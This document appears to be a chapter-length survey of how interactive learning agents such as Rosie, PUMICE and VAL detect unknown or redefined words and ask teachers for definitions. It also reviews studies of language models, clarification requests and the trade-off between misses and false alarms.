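Rosie arranges the predicates in a tree, with tests on single objects at the bottom and tests on pairs above them. It applies each test only to objects that passed the tests below it. For example, in a scene with three blocks and three locations, Rosie could test "below" on 30 ordered pairs of objects. If it first finds the large block and the medium block, it has only one pair left to test.

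In plain pseudocode, the function looks like this:

```
GROUND(term):
    if something in the scene satisfies the term:
        stop, because the term is grounded
    if the term has no definition:
        ask the teacher for one
    for each part of the definition:
        if nothing in the scene satisfies the part:
            add GROUND(part) to the list of options
    add GROUND(term) to the list of options,
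        in case the term needs a new definition
    use the heuristics to choose an option, and carry it out
```

Kirk lists the heuristics in order of priority. Rosie first prefers a term whose inputs already have results, since it can't check a definition without something to apply it to. After that, it prefers a term lower in the tree to one that depends on it, and part of a description to the whole. The published function doesn't show what happens after the chosen option finishes, but the worked examples imply that Rosie tests the original term again and chooses another option if the test still fails.

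Rosie may ask about a word it already knows if nothing in the scene fits the stored meaning, as with "the red cylinder". However, if Rosie has stored several meanings for a word, the wrong one may fit.

### Learning "three in a row"

Kirk and Laird illustrate the function with the goal of Tic-Tac-Toe, played with red and blue blocks on a three-by-three grid. Rosie plays red and numbers everything it sees from 1 to 16, starting with the nine locations.

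The teacher begins by naming the goal "three-in-a-row". Rosie asks the teacher to set it up, and the teacher places the blocks so that red has won. When Rosie asks for the conditions, the teacher replies, "The goal is that three of the captured locations are in a line." Rosie translates this into four predicates:

three-in-a-row(x₁, x₂) = locations(x₂) ∧ captured(x₂) ∧ choose-3(x₁, x₂) ∧ line(x₁)

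Here, x₂ is a set of captured locations and x₁ is a set of three locations taken from it. The predicate "choose-3" is a primitive function that lists every possible set of three. Rosie also has built-in knowledge of how people refer to this function, so it can interpret "three of the captured locations" without being taught.

At this point, nothing satisfies "captured", "choose-3" or "line". "Captured" is lowest in the tree, and the other two depend on it, so Rosie asks the teacher to define it first. The teacher says, "If a location is below a red block then it is captured." By Kirk's rule for repeated conditions, Rosie drops "location" and keeps the rest:

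captured(x) = below(x, y) ∧ red(y) ∧ block(y)

Every part of this definition is a primitive, so Rosie can test it immediately. It finds red blocks on locations 1, 4, 7 and 9. Rosie can then apply "choose-3" without asking the teacher anything, which produces four sets. "Line" is still undefined, so Rosie asks for a definition. The teacher says, "If the locations are linear then they are in a line." "Linear" is one of the spatial relations Rosie starts with, so it can test the four sets, and only one passes.

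| Predicate | Source of its meaning | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| locations | Primitive | 1 to 9 |
| captured | First definition | 1, 4, 7, 9 |
| choose-3 | Primitive | {1, 4, 7}, {1, 4, 9}, {1, 7, 9}, {4, 7, 9} |
| line | Second definition | {1, 4, 7} |

The whole goal is now satisfied, with {1, 4, 7} as x₁ and {1, 4, 7, 9} as x₂, and the function stops. If we replace the two learned terms with their definitions, the goal reads as follows:

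three-in-a-row(x₁, x₂) = locations(x₂) ∧ (each location in x₂ is below a red block) ∧ choose-3(x₁, x₂) ∧ linear(x₁)

This formula doesn't contain the numbers 1, 4 or 7. Rosie used the example only to check the goal's meaning, so it can recognise a win anywhere on the board after seeing one. The 2012 preposition learner instead built its meanings from examples.

The definition of "captured" combines three primitives into a concept that Rosie didn't have, while the definition of "in a line" only connects a new phrase to a test that Rosie already had, called "linear". If the designers had left out "linear", the teacher would have had to define "in a line" through something else, such as locations sharing a row or a column.

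Rosie stores "captured" and "line" as separate terms, so a teacher can use them again in other games. It learned 40 games and puzzles this way. If the pieces change colour in the next game, the teacher only has to redefine "captured" and can keep the rest of the goal.

### When the questions stop

The function can stop only when something in the scene satisfies the term. Testing a defined term requires testing its parts, which may have parts of their own. Each branch therefore has to end in a test that Rosie can run directly, either a primitive or a term it learned earlier that rests on primitives.

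A definition can contain another unknown word as long as the teacher can define that word too. Kirk gives an example from a puzzle in which managers and actors cross a river. The teacher says that Rosie can move the boat and a person on the current bank onto the opposite bank. Rosie asks what "current" means, and the teacher explains that the current bank is the one below the boat. But Rosie can detect only "on" in this environment, so it finds nothing that satisfies "below" and asks about that as well. The teacher says that if a block is on an object, the object is below the block. Rosie can now test "below", then "current", and then return to the original sentence. It learns "opposite" as "not current" and "person" as a block that isn't a boat. When the teacher then describes how to ferry two people at once, Rosie doesn't need to ask any questions.

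Kirk and Laird don't report what Rosie does with circular definitions, but the algorithm seems to allow an endless loop. Kirk's list of teaching sentences contains one that defines "below" through "on" and another that defines "on" through "below". Each is useful to an agent that has the other relation as a primitive. An agent that has neither and is taught both sentences would have to ground "on" to ground "below", and "below" to ground "on". It could ask for a new definition, but since both words already have one, the heuristics favour grounding the terms in the existing definitions. The published function doesn't check whether a term is already being grounded, so an agent that followed it literally could keep alternating between the two words.

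A designer could prevent circular definitions by having the agent keep a list of the terms it is trying to ground. The agent could then reject any definition that used one of them and ask for another. Rosie already keeps its unfinished questions in a stack, which would contain most of the information needed. The teacher could also break the circle by showing the agent one block on another, as in the 2012 preposition lessons.

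A chain of definitions can also go on without repeating itself. If a teacher explains "yours" through "belongs to", and "belongs to" through "owns", each answer leads to another question, and the function sets no limit on how many the agent may ask. This too is an inference from the algorithm. The chain ends only if the teacher finds something that the agent can observe. In one of Kirk's games, the teacher does this by telling Rosie that a block is "your block" if it is red. Rosie has no concept of ownership but doesn't need one in this game, because colour shows who owns each piece.

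The test can also fail when no definition is missing. Suppose Rosie already knows "captured" and "in a line", but the teacher sets up a board with only two red blocks. "Captured" would return two locations, "choose-3" couldn't form a set of three, and "line" would have nothing to test. By the logic of the function, Rosie would look for a new definition, although the teacher only needs to add a block. Kirk's method therefore relies on the teacher to set up the example correctly.

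### Resolving undefined concepts on a phone

Rosie's teachers were researchers who knew roughly which words it could ground, but most people who instruct an agent don't know this. Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations*, studied the problem among phone users and built PUMICE, an Android agent, to address it.

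In an initial online survey, 58 people described how they would tell a phone agent to do an everyday task that depended on a condition, such as playing different music at different times of day. Of those who saw only a picture of the task, 33% used a vague or unclear concept, such as "daytime" without any hours, compared with 9% of those who also saw a screenshot of an app with the relevant information, such as the current time. Participants also expected the agent to know common-sense concepts like "weekend" and "sunset time".

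PUMICE lets users start with undefined concepts and explain them afterwards. Its parser puts a placeholder wherever it can't interpret part of a sentence, and uses the rest of the sentence to work out whether the missing part is a procedure, a condition that is true or false, or a value such as a number. The agent then works through the placeholders, following each explanation to the end before moving on to the next.

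Li and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants an iced cappuccino if it's hot. PUMICE has no knowledge of weather or coffee, but it recognises the "if" and so treats "hot" as a condition. It asks how to tell whether it's hot, and the user says that the temperature has to be above 85 degrees Fahrenheit. PUMICE can interpret the comparison but not "temperature", which it treats as a value that can be compared with 85 degrees. It asks how to find this value, and the user opens a weather app. PUMICE highlights the items on the screen that could be temperatures, to make the right one easier to find, and the user presses on the current reading.

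PUMICE then asks how to order the drink, and the user demonstrates this in the Starbucks app. Next, it asks what to do if the weather isn't hot. The user can answer "order a cup of hot latte" without another demonstration, because PUMICE has already found the other drinks in the app's menus and learned to order any of them.

PUMICE's procedure is recursive, like Rosie's. Rosie's definitions have to end in primitives that its designers chose, but PUMICE can also end a chain of definitions with a demonstration in any app that shows the right information, so users can add new sources of values themselves. The designers still decide how PUMICE can combine those values. In this version, a condition could contain only one comparison (greater than, less than, or equal to). Users couldn't define a condition as "cold and raining" or ask whether one taxi was at least ten dollars more expensive than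 another.

The apps also help users choose terms that the agent can ground. In a later paper, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration in GUI-Based Interactive Task Learning Agents*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) observe that people often explain one unknown concept with another because they don't know what the agent knows. Someone who wants the window open when it's hot might define "hot" as "when I'm sweating". No phone app displays this, so the agent can't use the explanation. If the agent directs the user to its apps, the user is more likely to mention the temperature.

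To test PUMICE, Li and colleagues recruited ten people aged 19 to 35. Six had never programmed or had used only tools like spreadsheet functions, and the other four had some programming experience. After a five-minute tutorial, each participant taught PUMICE four tasks in random order:

- ordering iced or hot coffee depending on the temperature
- setting an early alarm if the traffic was heavy
- booking a hotel room if it was cheap, and otherwise requesting a ride home
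- ordering a pizza if there was enough money left in the food budget

The researchers presented the tasks mostly as pictures so that participants had to use their own words. All ten completed the four tasks, taking 19.4 to 25 minutes in total. Programmers took 22.1 minutes on average and the others 23.1, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. On a seven-point scale, participants rated PUMICE 6.2 on average for ease of use, 6.1 for naturalness and 6.9 for usefulness.

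These results are encouraging, but the study's design made success likely. The researchers asked participants to keep trying until the automation worked, so the completion rate doesn't show how often a first explanation failed. They also showed participants the available apps and advised them in the tutorial to explain new concepts using things they could find in those apps. This removed much of the difficulty that the later paper describes. The study had no comparison group because the researchers found no other tool that let non-programmers do the tasks. With only ten participants, a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about a quarter.

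Most of the problems came from speech recognition, which sometimes misheard people or cut them off. The parser also made mistakes, such as interpreting one participant's description of a commute as "worse than 30 minutes" to mean less than 30 minutes. The participant corrected the error when PUMICE asked about it. In interviews, some participants questioned whether teaching was worth the effort. One thought PUMICE should "just know" how to check the weather, as other assistants do. Another said that unless a task was very repetitive, it would be quicker to do it by hand in five taps.

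### Spoken definitions of actions

An agent that reads typed text gets the spelling of a new word, but a robot that learns from speech first has to notice that it has heard an unfamiliar word. Scheutz and colleagues built a robot that does this and then learns the word's meaning recursively. In their demonstration, a person asks it to pass a plate. "Pass" isn't in the speech recogniser's vocabulary, so the recogniser labels the sound UT1 and sends "UT1 the plate" to the parser. The parser infers from the position of UT1 that it must be an action performed on the plate. The robot then looks for a procedure called UT1, finds none, and says that it doesn't know how to do that.

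The person starts to explain passing with "Pick up the plate", which the robot doesn't know how to do either. It first learns to pick up the plate by finding it, grabbing it and moving it up. The person then adds the two remaining steps for passing, which are moving the plate forward and releasing it. The robot combines all of this into a procedure for passing that includes the one for picking up.

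This is the same kind of recursion as in Rosie's games, but the robot learns a sequence of actions rather than a test it can apply to a scene. It therefore can't check the definition against an example as Rosie can. It also follows the lesson literally, and won't look for a plate unless the person tells it to. Scheutz and colleagues report a success rate of nearly 100% when they repeat the lesson, but they don't say how many times they did so, and their main evidence is an uncut video of the robot. They argue that such trials measure the quality of what the robot learned, which depends on its cameras and grip, rather than the quality of the learning method.

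*Teaching Robots Generalizable Hierarchical Tasks Through Natural Language Instruction* (Suddrey, Lehnert and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that starts with a small set of primitive tasks and learns more complex ones from these through language alone, up to cleaning a table. The agent works out from the teacher's explanation what has to be true before a task can begin and what will be true afterwards. It also uses general knowledge about its surroundings to fill in information that the teacher leaves out. It therefore depends less on a complete explanation and can use a task in new situations without another lesson. Suddrey and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulation and on Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot.

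## Familiar words used in a new sense

Rosie asks about any word it can't find in memory, but this doesn't mean that such an agent will notice every gap in its knowledge. In 2012, Mohan and colleagues presented something close to that ability as an advantage of interactive learning, since the teacher can rely on the agent to start a lesson when it needs one.

This conclusion depends on two false assumptions about language. The first is that every concept an instruction requires has a word in the sentence. The second is that any meaning the agent finds for a word is the one the teacher intended. If both were true, an agent that lacked a required concept would find no meaning for the word that stands for it, because the only meaning it could find is the one it lacks. The lookup would fail and the agent would ask.

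### Missing concepts without missing words

People leave out what they expect a listener to see or know. Mohan and colleagues give two examples in their 2016 account of how Rosie understands language. "Take out the trash" leaves out where the trash should go, and "move the red cylinder to the table" leaves out how the cylinder should be positioned relative to the table. Rosie fills in such details from what it perceives and what it has learned. If the omitted detail is a concept Rosie has never learned, Rosie has no word to look up.

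Rosie also catches some of these cases when it can't carry out any reading of a command. It then asks the teacher to show it an example of the task. But an omission often leaves a reading that the agent can carry out. For example, if a robot that had only ever used one bin were asked to take out the trash in a household that puts glass and paper in separate bins, it would put everything in one bin and have no reason to ask.

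### Stored meanings that aren't the intended ones

The assumption that a retrieved meaning is correct fails when a teacher uses a familiar word in a sense the agent hasn't learned, as when the crew calls its soup pot "the kettle". Kirk's example is "empty". An agent that learns Tic-Tac-Toe with written marks learns that an empty square is one without a mark, but in Othello an empty square is one without a piece. If the agent learns Tic-Tac-Toe first, its lookup of "empty" will succeed when it starts Othello, but will return the Tic-Tac-Toe meaning.

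Programs that label word senses have the same problem. Erk's 2006 paper *Unknown word sense detection as outlier detection* describes a program's analysis of a sentence from *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in which "prepared" means mentally ready. The program's list of senses lacked this one, so it labelled the word as a term for preparing food.

Even large dictionaries lack many of the senses people use. Schlechtweg, Sköldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Non-recorded Sense Detection for Swedish through Word Sense Induction*, studied 1,175 words that have only one sense in a comprehensive Swedish dictionary. For each word, a program sorted 25 sentences from news reports into groups by the word's meaning, and it found more than one group for 219 words. Lexicographers checked 153 of these and found an unrecorded sense for 87 (57%). The Swedish word for "shop window", for example, can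 also refer to an arena that is a good advertisement for its town. The lexicographers also checked 21 of the words with a single group and found no unrecorded senses. If the 57% rate applies to all 219, about one in ten of the 1,175 words had an unrecorded sense in just 25 sentences.

The lookup test also becomes less useful as an agent learns. A new agent has few word meanings, so most gaps in its knowledge cause failed lookups. After many games, it has meanings for "clear", "captured" and "empty", and its lookups will succeed even when a new game uses the words differently. Researchers call it interference when earlier learning leads an agent to misread a new task. Kirk describes a simple case in which a player's pieces are red in one game and the opponent's are red in the next, so Rosie would misunderstand "their pieces" in the second game.

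### One reading for each combination of meanings

In 2019, Kirk and Laird extended Rosie to handle words with several stored meanings. When a description contains such words, Rosie builds a separate reading for each combination of their meanings. If *n* words have *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₙ meanings, the number of readings is:

*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

Three words with two meanings each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings. The number of readings grows exponentially with the number of ambiguous words, but each description is only one sentence long. Across 60 games, Kirk never found more than four ambiguous terms in a description. Four words with two meanings each would give 16 readings, which Rosie can easily check.

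Rosie then tests each reading against the scene the teacher has set up as an example. If no reading fits, the Recursive Grounding Function looks for a term to define. If exactly one fits, Rosie learns it without asking anything. If several fit, Rosie looks for a difference it can ask about:

- It counts how many goals, actions or failures each reading finds in the scene. If the numbers differ, it asks the teacher which is right.
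- If they don't differ, it counts the results for terms within the description, such as the number of clear locations, and asks about those.
- If these numbers are also the same, it asks the teacher to set up another scene. It keeps doing this until it can choose a single reading.

The teacher can answer a counting question by looking at the board, without knowing how Rosie represents the words. But each question in the published dialogues offers a choice of only two numbers. If all eight readings in the example above fitted the scene, Rosie would need at least three such questions to identify the intended one.

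### The meaning of "clear" in Frogs and Toads

Frogs and Toads is a puzzle played on a row of squares, with frogs on one side, toads on the other and an empty square between them. The goal is to swap the two sides by moving one animal at a time, either onto the next square or over an occupied one.

In Kirk and Laird's example, the row has five locations, and Rosie has already learned two meanings of "clear". In a block-stacking puzzle, a location was clear if nothing was above it. In KenKen, a number puzzle, a location was clear if it was unmarked.

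The teacher says that if a toad is to the right of a clear location, Rosie can move the toad there. With the block-stacking definition of "clear", Rosie finds one legal move, to location 3. With the KenKen definition, it finds two, because location 4 is occupied but has no mark on it, so it counts as clear. Rosie asks, "How many actions are present two or one?" The teacher says one, and Rosie learns the rule with the block-stacking definition.

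The teacher then describes another move, in which a toad jumps over a frog onto a clear location. In this lesson's scene, both definitions give the same single move, because the frog's position leaves the toad only one place to land. Rosie can't choose between the definitions by asking how many moves there are, but they give different numbers of clear locations, so it asks whether there are one or five. The teacher says one. If Rosie had kept the KenKen definition because it gave the right move, it might later have tried to land a toad on an occupied square.

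Rosie asks about "clear" in both lessons because it builds a new set of readings for each description. The published procedure gives no preference to a meaning that the teacher has already confirmed for the same puzzle.

Counting doesn't help if the scene is symmetrical. Suppose Rosie has learned from earlier games that "captured" can mean either "below a red block" or "below a blue block". The teacher then sets up a Tic-Tac-Toe board with equal numbers of red and blue blocks and three in a row of each colour. Both definitions give one winning line and the same number of captured locations, so Rosie asks for another scene. If only red has won in the new scene, only the red definition fits. If both colours have won but there are more red blocks than blue, Rosie can ask how many locations are captured.

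These examples show that the method can work, but not how often it does. Kirk and Laird relied on case studies because it was too hard to predict Rosie's questions and script the answers. In a much larger test, Rosie learned 40 games correctly in each of 1,000 random orders. But they worded the lessons to give each term only one meaning, so the perfect result is not evidence that Rosie can deal with interference.

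### When only the wrong meaning fits

Rosie's algorithm implies that Rosie can make a serious error. If the teacher sets up the scene and answers every question correctly, and Rosie perceives everything in the scene, then the intended meaning must fit the scene. If Rosie knows that meaning, either it is the only one that fits or Rosie asks which of several is intended. If Rosie doesn't know it, the outcome depends on whether the other meanings it knows happen to fit.

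| Readings that fit the scene | Rosie has the intended meaning | Rosie lacks the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible, because the intended reading fits | Rosie looks for a term to define, and can discover the gap |
| One | Rosie learns the intended meaning | Rosie learns a wrong meaning without asking |
| Several | Rosie asks questions until it finds the intended meaning | Rosie asks questions, but all its readings are wrong |

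When several wrong readings fit, the teacher may notice a problem because the right number of legal moves might not be among those Rosie offers. The teacher gets no such warning if only one wrong reading fits. For example, if Rosie knew only the KenKen meaning of "clear" when it started Frogs and Toads, it would find two legal moves, have no other reading to compare them with, and learn that a toad can move onto an occupied square.

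Kirk observed this kind of error in an experiment with modified versions of KenKen, Frogs and Toads and the Eight Puzzle, a sliding-tile game. Kirk taught Rosie the three games in all six possible orders, with words and scenes chosen to cause problems. In one case, "clear" should have meant "not covered", but Rosie used the meaning it had learned from KenKen, "not marked". This gave a single reading that fitted the scene, so Rosie learned it without asking. Kirk notes that both the agent and the teacher may be unaware of such an error. The error also shortened the lesson. Since the experiment measured transfer by the number of words needed to teach each game, the error would have looked like a success if judged by word count alone.

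Kirk describes two similar errors. In one, an optional table of synonyms and antonyms lets Rosie try "not filled" as a meaning of "clear". If Rosie has learned from Sudoku that a filled location has a value, it can apply that definition to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of blocks. None of the blocks has a value, so they would all count as clear, even those at the bottom of the stack. The other error occurs when Rosie learns Tic-Tac-Toe with red and blue pieces and then plays with black and red ones. Rosie doesn't ask for a new definition of "yours" and mistakes its opponent's red pieces for its own.

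Both errors with "clear" come from definitions that require something to be absent. "Not marked" and "has no value" are true of everything in a scene without marks or values, so an agent can't rule them out there. If the teacher pointed to a covered location and said it wasn't clear, an agent that could learn from counterexamples would have to reject "not marked". Kirk suggests that Rosie could instead ask for confirmation before using an old meaning in a new task, but this would require more questions.

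### Noticing a new sense from its context

An agent might also notice that a word appears in an unusual context. To test this, Erk hid one sense of each word from a program and checked whether it could recognise sentences that used the hidden sense. The program's confidence in its own labels was a poor guide, since even the most generous threshold caught only 17% of these sentences. Confidence is no help for a word with a single stored sense, because the program has no alternatives and always reports the highest possible confidence.

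Comparing the sentences themselves worked much better. Erk's method finds the known sentence *t* that is most similar to the new sentence *x*, and then the known sentence *t*′ that is most similar to *t*. It calculates the following ratio, in which *d* is the distance between two sentences:

*d*(*x*, *t*) / *d*(*t*, *t*′)

If the ratio is above 1, the new sentence is farther from the known examples than those examples are from each other, and the program flags it as a possible new sense. With additional examples from related words, the best version caught 82% of the sentences with hidden senses, and 77% of its flags were correct. But Erk put all the sentences with the hidden sense into the test set and only about a fifth of the other sentences. New senses are probably rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

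### Language models and missing definitions

Language models have learned from far more text than these earlier systems, and they often adopt a new definition when someone states it. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, told nine models that certain Mandarin words had new meanings, for example that the word for "programmer" meant "apple", and asked them to translate sentences into English. The models used the new meaning in 75% of their responses. They did so less often for common words (71%) than for rare ones (79%), so the familiar meanings still had some influence. But seven of the nine models used the new meaning most of the time even when told to ignore it.

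Inferring a new meaning that nobody has stated is much harder for a model. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) gave a model sentences like "The letter eats crumbs", in which "letter" replaces "mouse", then asked it to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey. The odd sentence made the model almost no more likely to answer "letter". Explicitly redefining the word raised the average probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59%. They tested only Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small and old model, and a single odd sentence is weak evidence for a new meaning.

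Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied the same problem with newer models. In their example, a distribution contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. That clause gives no hint that the word has a special meaning. The distributor doesn't have to report the use of a similar name that isn't listed, but one model got this wrong until it saw the definition.

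For a more controlled test, Wu and Xiao created vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. These contained common words with new meanings, common words with their usual meanings, and invented words. Each question had four possible answers, and the right one depended on what a term meant. The models first answered without seeing the definitions.

| Type of term | Number of questions | Errors by GPT-6-astra | Errors by DeepSeek V4 Flash |
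|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 156 | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 158 | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 142 | 4.2% | 14.8% |

GPT-6-astra's error rate was almost three times as high for redefined words as for invented ones. A lookup test like Rosie's would flag the invented words but miss the redefined ones, which caused the most errors. Random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, so the models must have used clues to the invented words in the passages or answer options. They may have made less use of such clues when a word already had a familiar meaning.

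GPT-6-astra had little trouble using definitions it was given. On a separate set of 1,244 questions that stated a new meaning for a word, it followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63% of the time. In the test with created vocabularies, adding a short definition cut GPT-6-astra's overall error rate from 18.2% to 1.8%. That drop probably overstates how well it understood the definitions, because a simple rule that matched words in the definition to words in the options would have found the right answer 69% of the time.

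Wu and Xiao also checked whether DeepSeek V4 Flash gave any signal that it was likely to be wrong. They sampled ten more answers to each question and recorded the model's stated confidence. They then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer would look more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one. This probability is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

For redefined words, disagreement among the ten answers scored 0.557 and stated confidence scored 0.463, neither clearly different from chance. Stated confidence scored 0.715 for invented words, so the model gave some warning when it didn't know a word but almost none when it knew the wrong meaning. A majority vote among the ten answers left 65% of the model's original errors on redefined words uncorrected.

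Asking the model to explain the term in its own words didn't help much either. Across 761 questions, this corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Giving it the real definition corrected 209 and made only 6 wrong.

A model wrote the questions and drafted the answer keys, and people have checked only a few of them. When two models reviewed 20 questions from the created vocabularies, both agreed with the key on 18. Both agreed on only 13 of 20 questions about real contracts, and on even fewer of those that Wu and Xiao based on Reddit glossaries and a cryptocurrency exchange's documentation. The results from the created vocabularies are therefore the most reliable, but they can't show how often people use familiar words in new senses. The multiple-choice format also didn't let the models ask for clarification, decline to answer or look up the definition. A model that would have asked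 what "Trademarks" meant in a conversation had to choose an answer, so the error rates don't show how often it would have missed the gap if it could ask.

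## How reliably learned models notice a gap

Rosie looks words up by their spelling, so it treats a synonym as an unknown word. If it has learned "pick up" and the teacher says "grab", it asks about "grab". Many newer agents instead use a language model to determine whether a phrase is known, and the model can match "grab" to "pick up" by meaning.

In *Interactive Learning of Hierarchical Tasks From Dialog With GPT*, Lawley and MacLellan (2023) built such an agent with GPT-3. They taught it the same actions that Suddrey and colleagues had taught their robot, but in looser language. The teacher said "pull your hand back" at one point and "bring it back to the original position" at another, and GPT-3 matched both to an action the agent already had. With a conventional parser, someone would have had to list the phrases as synonyms in advance.

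But a language model can also match a phrase to the wrong concept. In a later version of the agent, the model sometimes matched "get an onion" to an action for moving to a place. An agent that accepts this match will walk to the onion, leave it there, and never learn "get". A spelling lookup can't make this mistake with a word it has never stored.

Robot vision has a similar problem. Open-vocabulary object detectors accept any description instead of a fixed list of labels, but *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that they don't recognise every concept someone can describe. With a fixed list, a missing label at least shows that the detector lacks the concept.

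### Misses and false alarms

An agent can fail to notice a gap (a miss) or ask a question when there is no gap (a false alarm).

| | The agent asks | The agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| There is a gap | Gap noticed | Miss |
| There is no gap | False alarm | Correct silence |

The miss rate is the share of gaps that the agent fails to notice, and the false alarm rate is the share of instructions without gaps that it asks about. Many studies instead report recall, the share of gaps the agent notices, and precision, the share of its questions that concern a real gap.

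Judging an agent takes both rates, because it can avoid all misses by asking about every instruction, or all false alarms by never asking. The share of its questions that are needless also depends on how common gaps are. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 instructions contain a gap, and an agent has a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 10% each. It notices 45 gaps but also asks about 95 of the other 950 instructions, so about two thirds of its questions are needless.

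Learned models usually produce a score, and the designer or user chooses how high it must be before the agent acts. *EarlyCommit* (2026) presents a tool that lets a robot pick out an object while the person is still speaking. The robot acts once the probability of the most likely object reaches a threshold. Until then, it waits for the next word or asks which object the person means. With a threshold of 0.9, the user accepts a 10% risk of the wrong object. A higher threshold reduces that risk but means more waiting and questions.

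This only works if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the choices given a probability of 0.9 are right. The probabilities also have to cover the right possibilities. EarlyCommit scores the objects in the scene, so a low score shows doubt about which object the speaker means, but not whether the robot has the concept the speaker used.

### Matching and checking in VAL

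Lawley and MacLellan (2024), in *VAL*, developed their agent into the Verbal Apprentice Learner, which has two opportunities to notice an unknown action. It handles an instruction as follows:

1. A language model splits the instruction into steps, puts them in order, and replaces pronouns with the things they refer to.
2. For each step, the model picks an action from VAL's list of known actions or reports that none fits.
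3. If it picks an action, it also picks the objects involved.
4. The model turns the chosen action and objects back into a sentence and judges whether this means the same as the user's wording.

If no action fits at step 2, or the sentences don't match at step 4, VAL asks "How do I ...?" and applies the same procedure to the answer, much as PUMICE does with its users' explanations. For example, when a user tells VAL to cook an onion, it asks how. The user says to get an onion, put it in the pot and turn the pot on, and VAL then asks how to get an onion.

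The list of known actions prevents the model from making up abilities. When Lawley and MacLellan gave cooking tasks to a language model without the rest of VAL, the model added plausible steps such as washing the knife, although their game didn't allow washing.

The check at step 4 should catch errors like the one with "get an onion", because "move to the onion" isn't a paraphrase of it. But the check doesn't show why two sentences differ. If the model picks the right action but the wrong object, or the wrong action when the right one was also on the list, VAL will ask how to do something it can already do, and the user ends up teaching that action twice.

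To test VAL, Lawley and MacLellan asked 12 people with a lot of programming experience to teach it to make onion soup in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. VAL started with only two actions, moving to an object and pressing the space bar. Seven participants used a version based on GPT-3.5 and five used one based on GPT-4.

During the study, participants approved or corrected the model's decisions. They approved 82% of GPT-3.5's decisions at step 2 and 97% of GPT-4's, so GPT-4 was much better at matching. These rates don't measure how often either model missed a gap, because they combine cases where the model picked an unsuitable action, and may have missed a gap, with false alarms, where it found no match for an action that was on the list.

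VAL didn't use the automatic check in step 4 because participants were approving the matches. The researchers later calculated what the check would have decided and compared this with the participants' decisions. They report a false negative rate of 21% and a false positive rate of 1%, but don't say which decision counts as positive. Most likely, a positive decision means accepting a match. If so, the check would have accepted 79% of the matches that participants approved, which fits the researchers' estimate that it could remove about four fifths of the requests for confirmation. However, they also recommend "always accepting negative paraphrase decisions", which makes more sense if a positive decision means flagging a bad match.

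The difference greatly affects misses and false alarms. The following table shows what would happen to 100 steps that VAL has matched to known actions, assuming the approval rates give the share of correct matches. It leaves out questions that come from step 2.

| Version of VAL | Wrong matches it acts on | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no check | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, if "positive" means accepting a match | 0.2 | 17 |
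| GPT-3.5, if "positive" means flagging a match | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4, no check | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4, if "positive" means accepting a match | 0.03 | 20 |
| GPT-4, if "positive" means flagging a match | 0.6 | 1 |

On the more likely reading, the check almost eliminates wrong matches but rejects about a fifth of the right ones. This is worthwhile with GPT-3.5, where the check prevents 18 wrong matches and causes 17 needless questions. With GPT-4, it prevents only three wrong matches and causes 20 needless questions. The check is less useful with a better matcher because there are fewer wrong matches to prevent and more right ones to reject.

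Nine of the 12 participants taught VAL the whole task. Two others got as far as cooking the soup, and one didn't complete any stage. Software crashes stopped two of these three. Most participants could teach VAL with the help of its confirmation requests and an undo button, which ten of them used, but this doesn't show that VAL would have noticed enough gaps without those aids. VAL also mistook some sentences for commands. When two participants said "I want to teach you to ...", VAL interpreted this as an instruction to perform an action called "teach".

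### Predicting when people ask for clarification

A model could learn from people when to ask, instead of comparing an instruction with a list of known actions. The game CoDraw produces suitable examples. One player describes a clip-art scene in text messages, and another, the drawer, tries to reconstruct it without seeing it. Madureira and Schlangen (2023), in *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games*, labelled the drawers' messages in 9,993 games and found that 8,807 of them, about 11%, were requests for clarification. Drawers didn't have to ask, and almost 60% of the games contained no requests.

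They then trained a neural network to predict, after each instruction, whether the drawer would ask for clarification. They measured its average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.113, the share of turns with a request. The network scored only 0.347. Recognising a request after the drawer had made it was far easier, with a score of 0.988.

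Even the network's modest success at predicting requests may have come from learning about the players. When the researchers removed the drawer's earlier messages, the score on their validation data fell by 0.087, from 0.399. Removing the other player's earlier messages lowered it by 0.001. The network had probably learned that some drawers ask more than others, which helps little in judging whether an instruction is clear.

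One possible explanation is that the network only watched the game. A player who has to place a tree will notice that nobody has said where it goes, whereas an observer may not. Madureira and Schlangen (2024) tested this in *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* by training models to predict both the requests and the drawer's actions, such as adding, moving or resizing a piece.

| Model | When to ask | What to ask about |
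|---|---|---|
| Observes the dialogue and available pieces | 0.384 | 0.697 |
| Also predicts the drawer's actions (best version) | 0.393 | 0.753 |
| Sees the canvas before and after, and identifies the actions (best version) | 0.416 | 0.739 |

Predicting actions barely helped the models decide when to ask. It helped more with identifying which pieces a question was about, but that task used only turns where the drawer had asked something, so the models did not have to detect that there was a problem.

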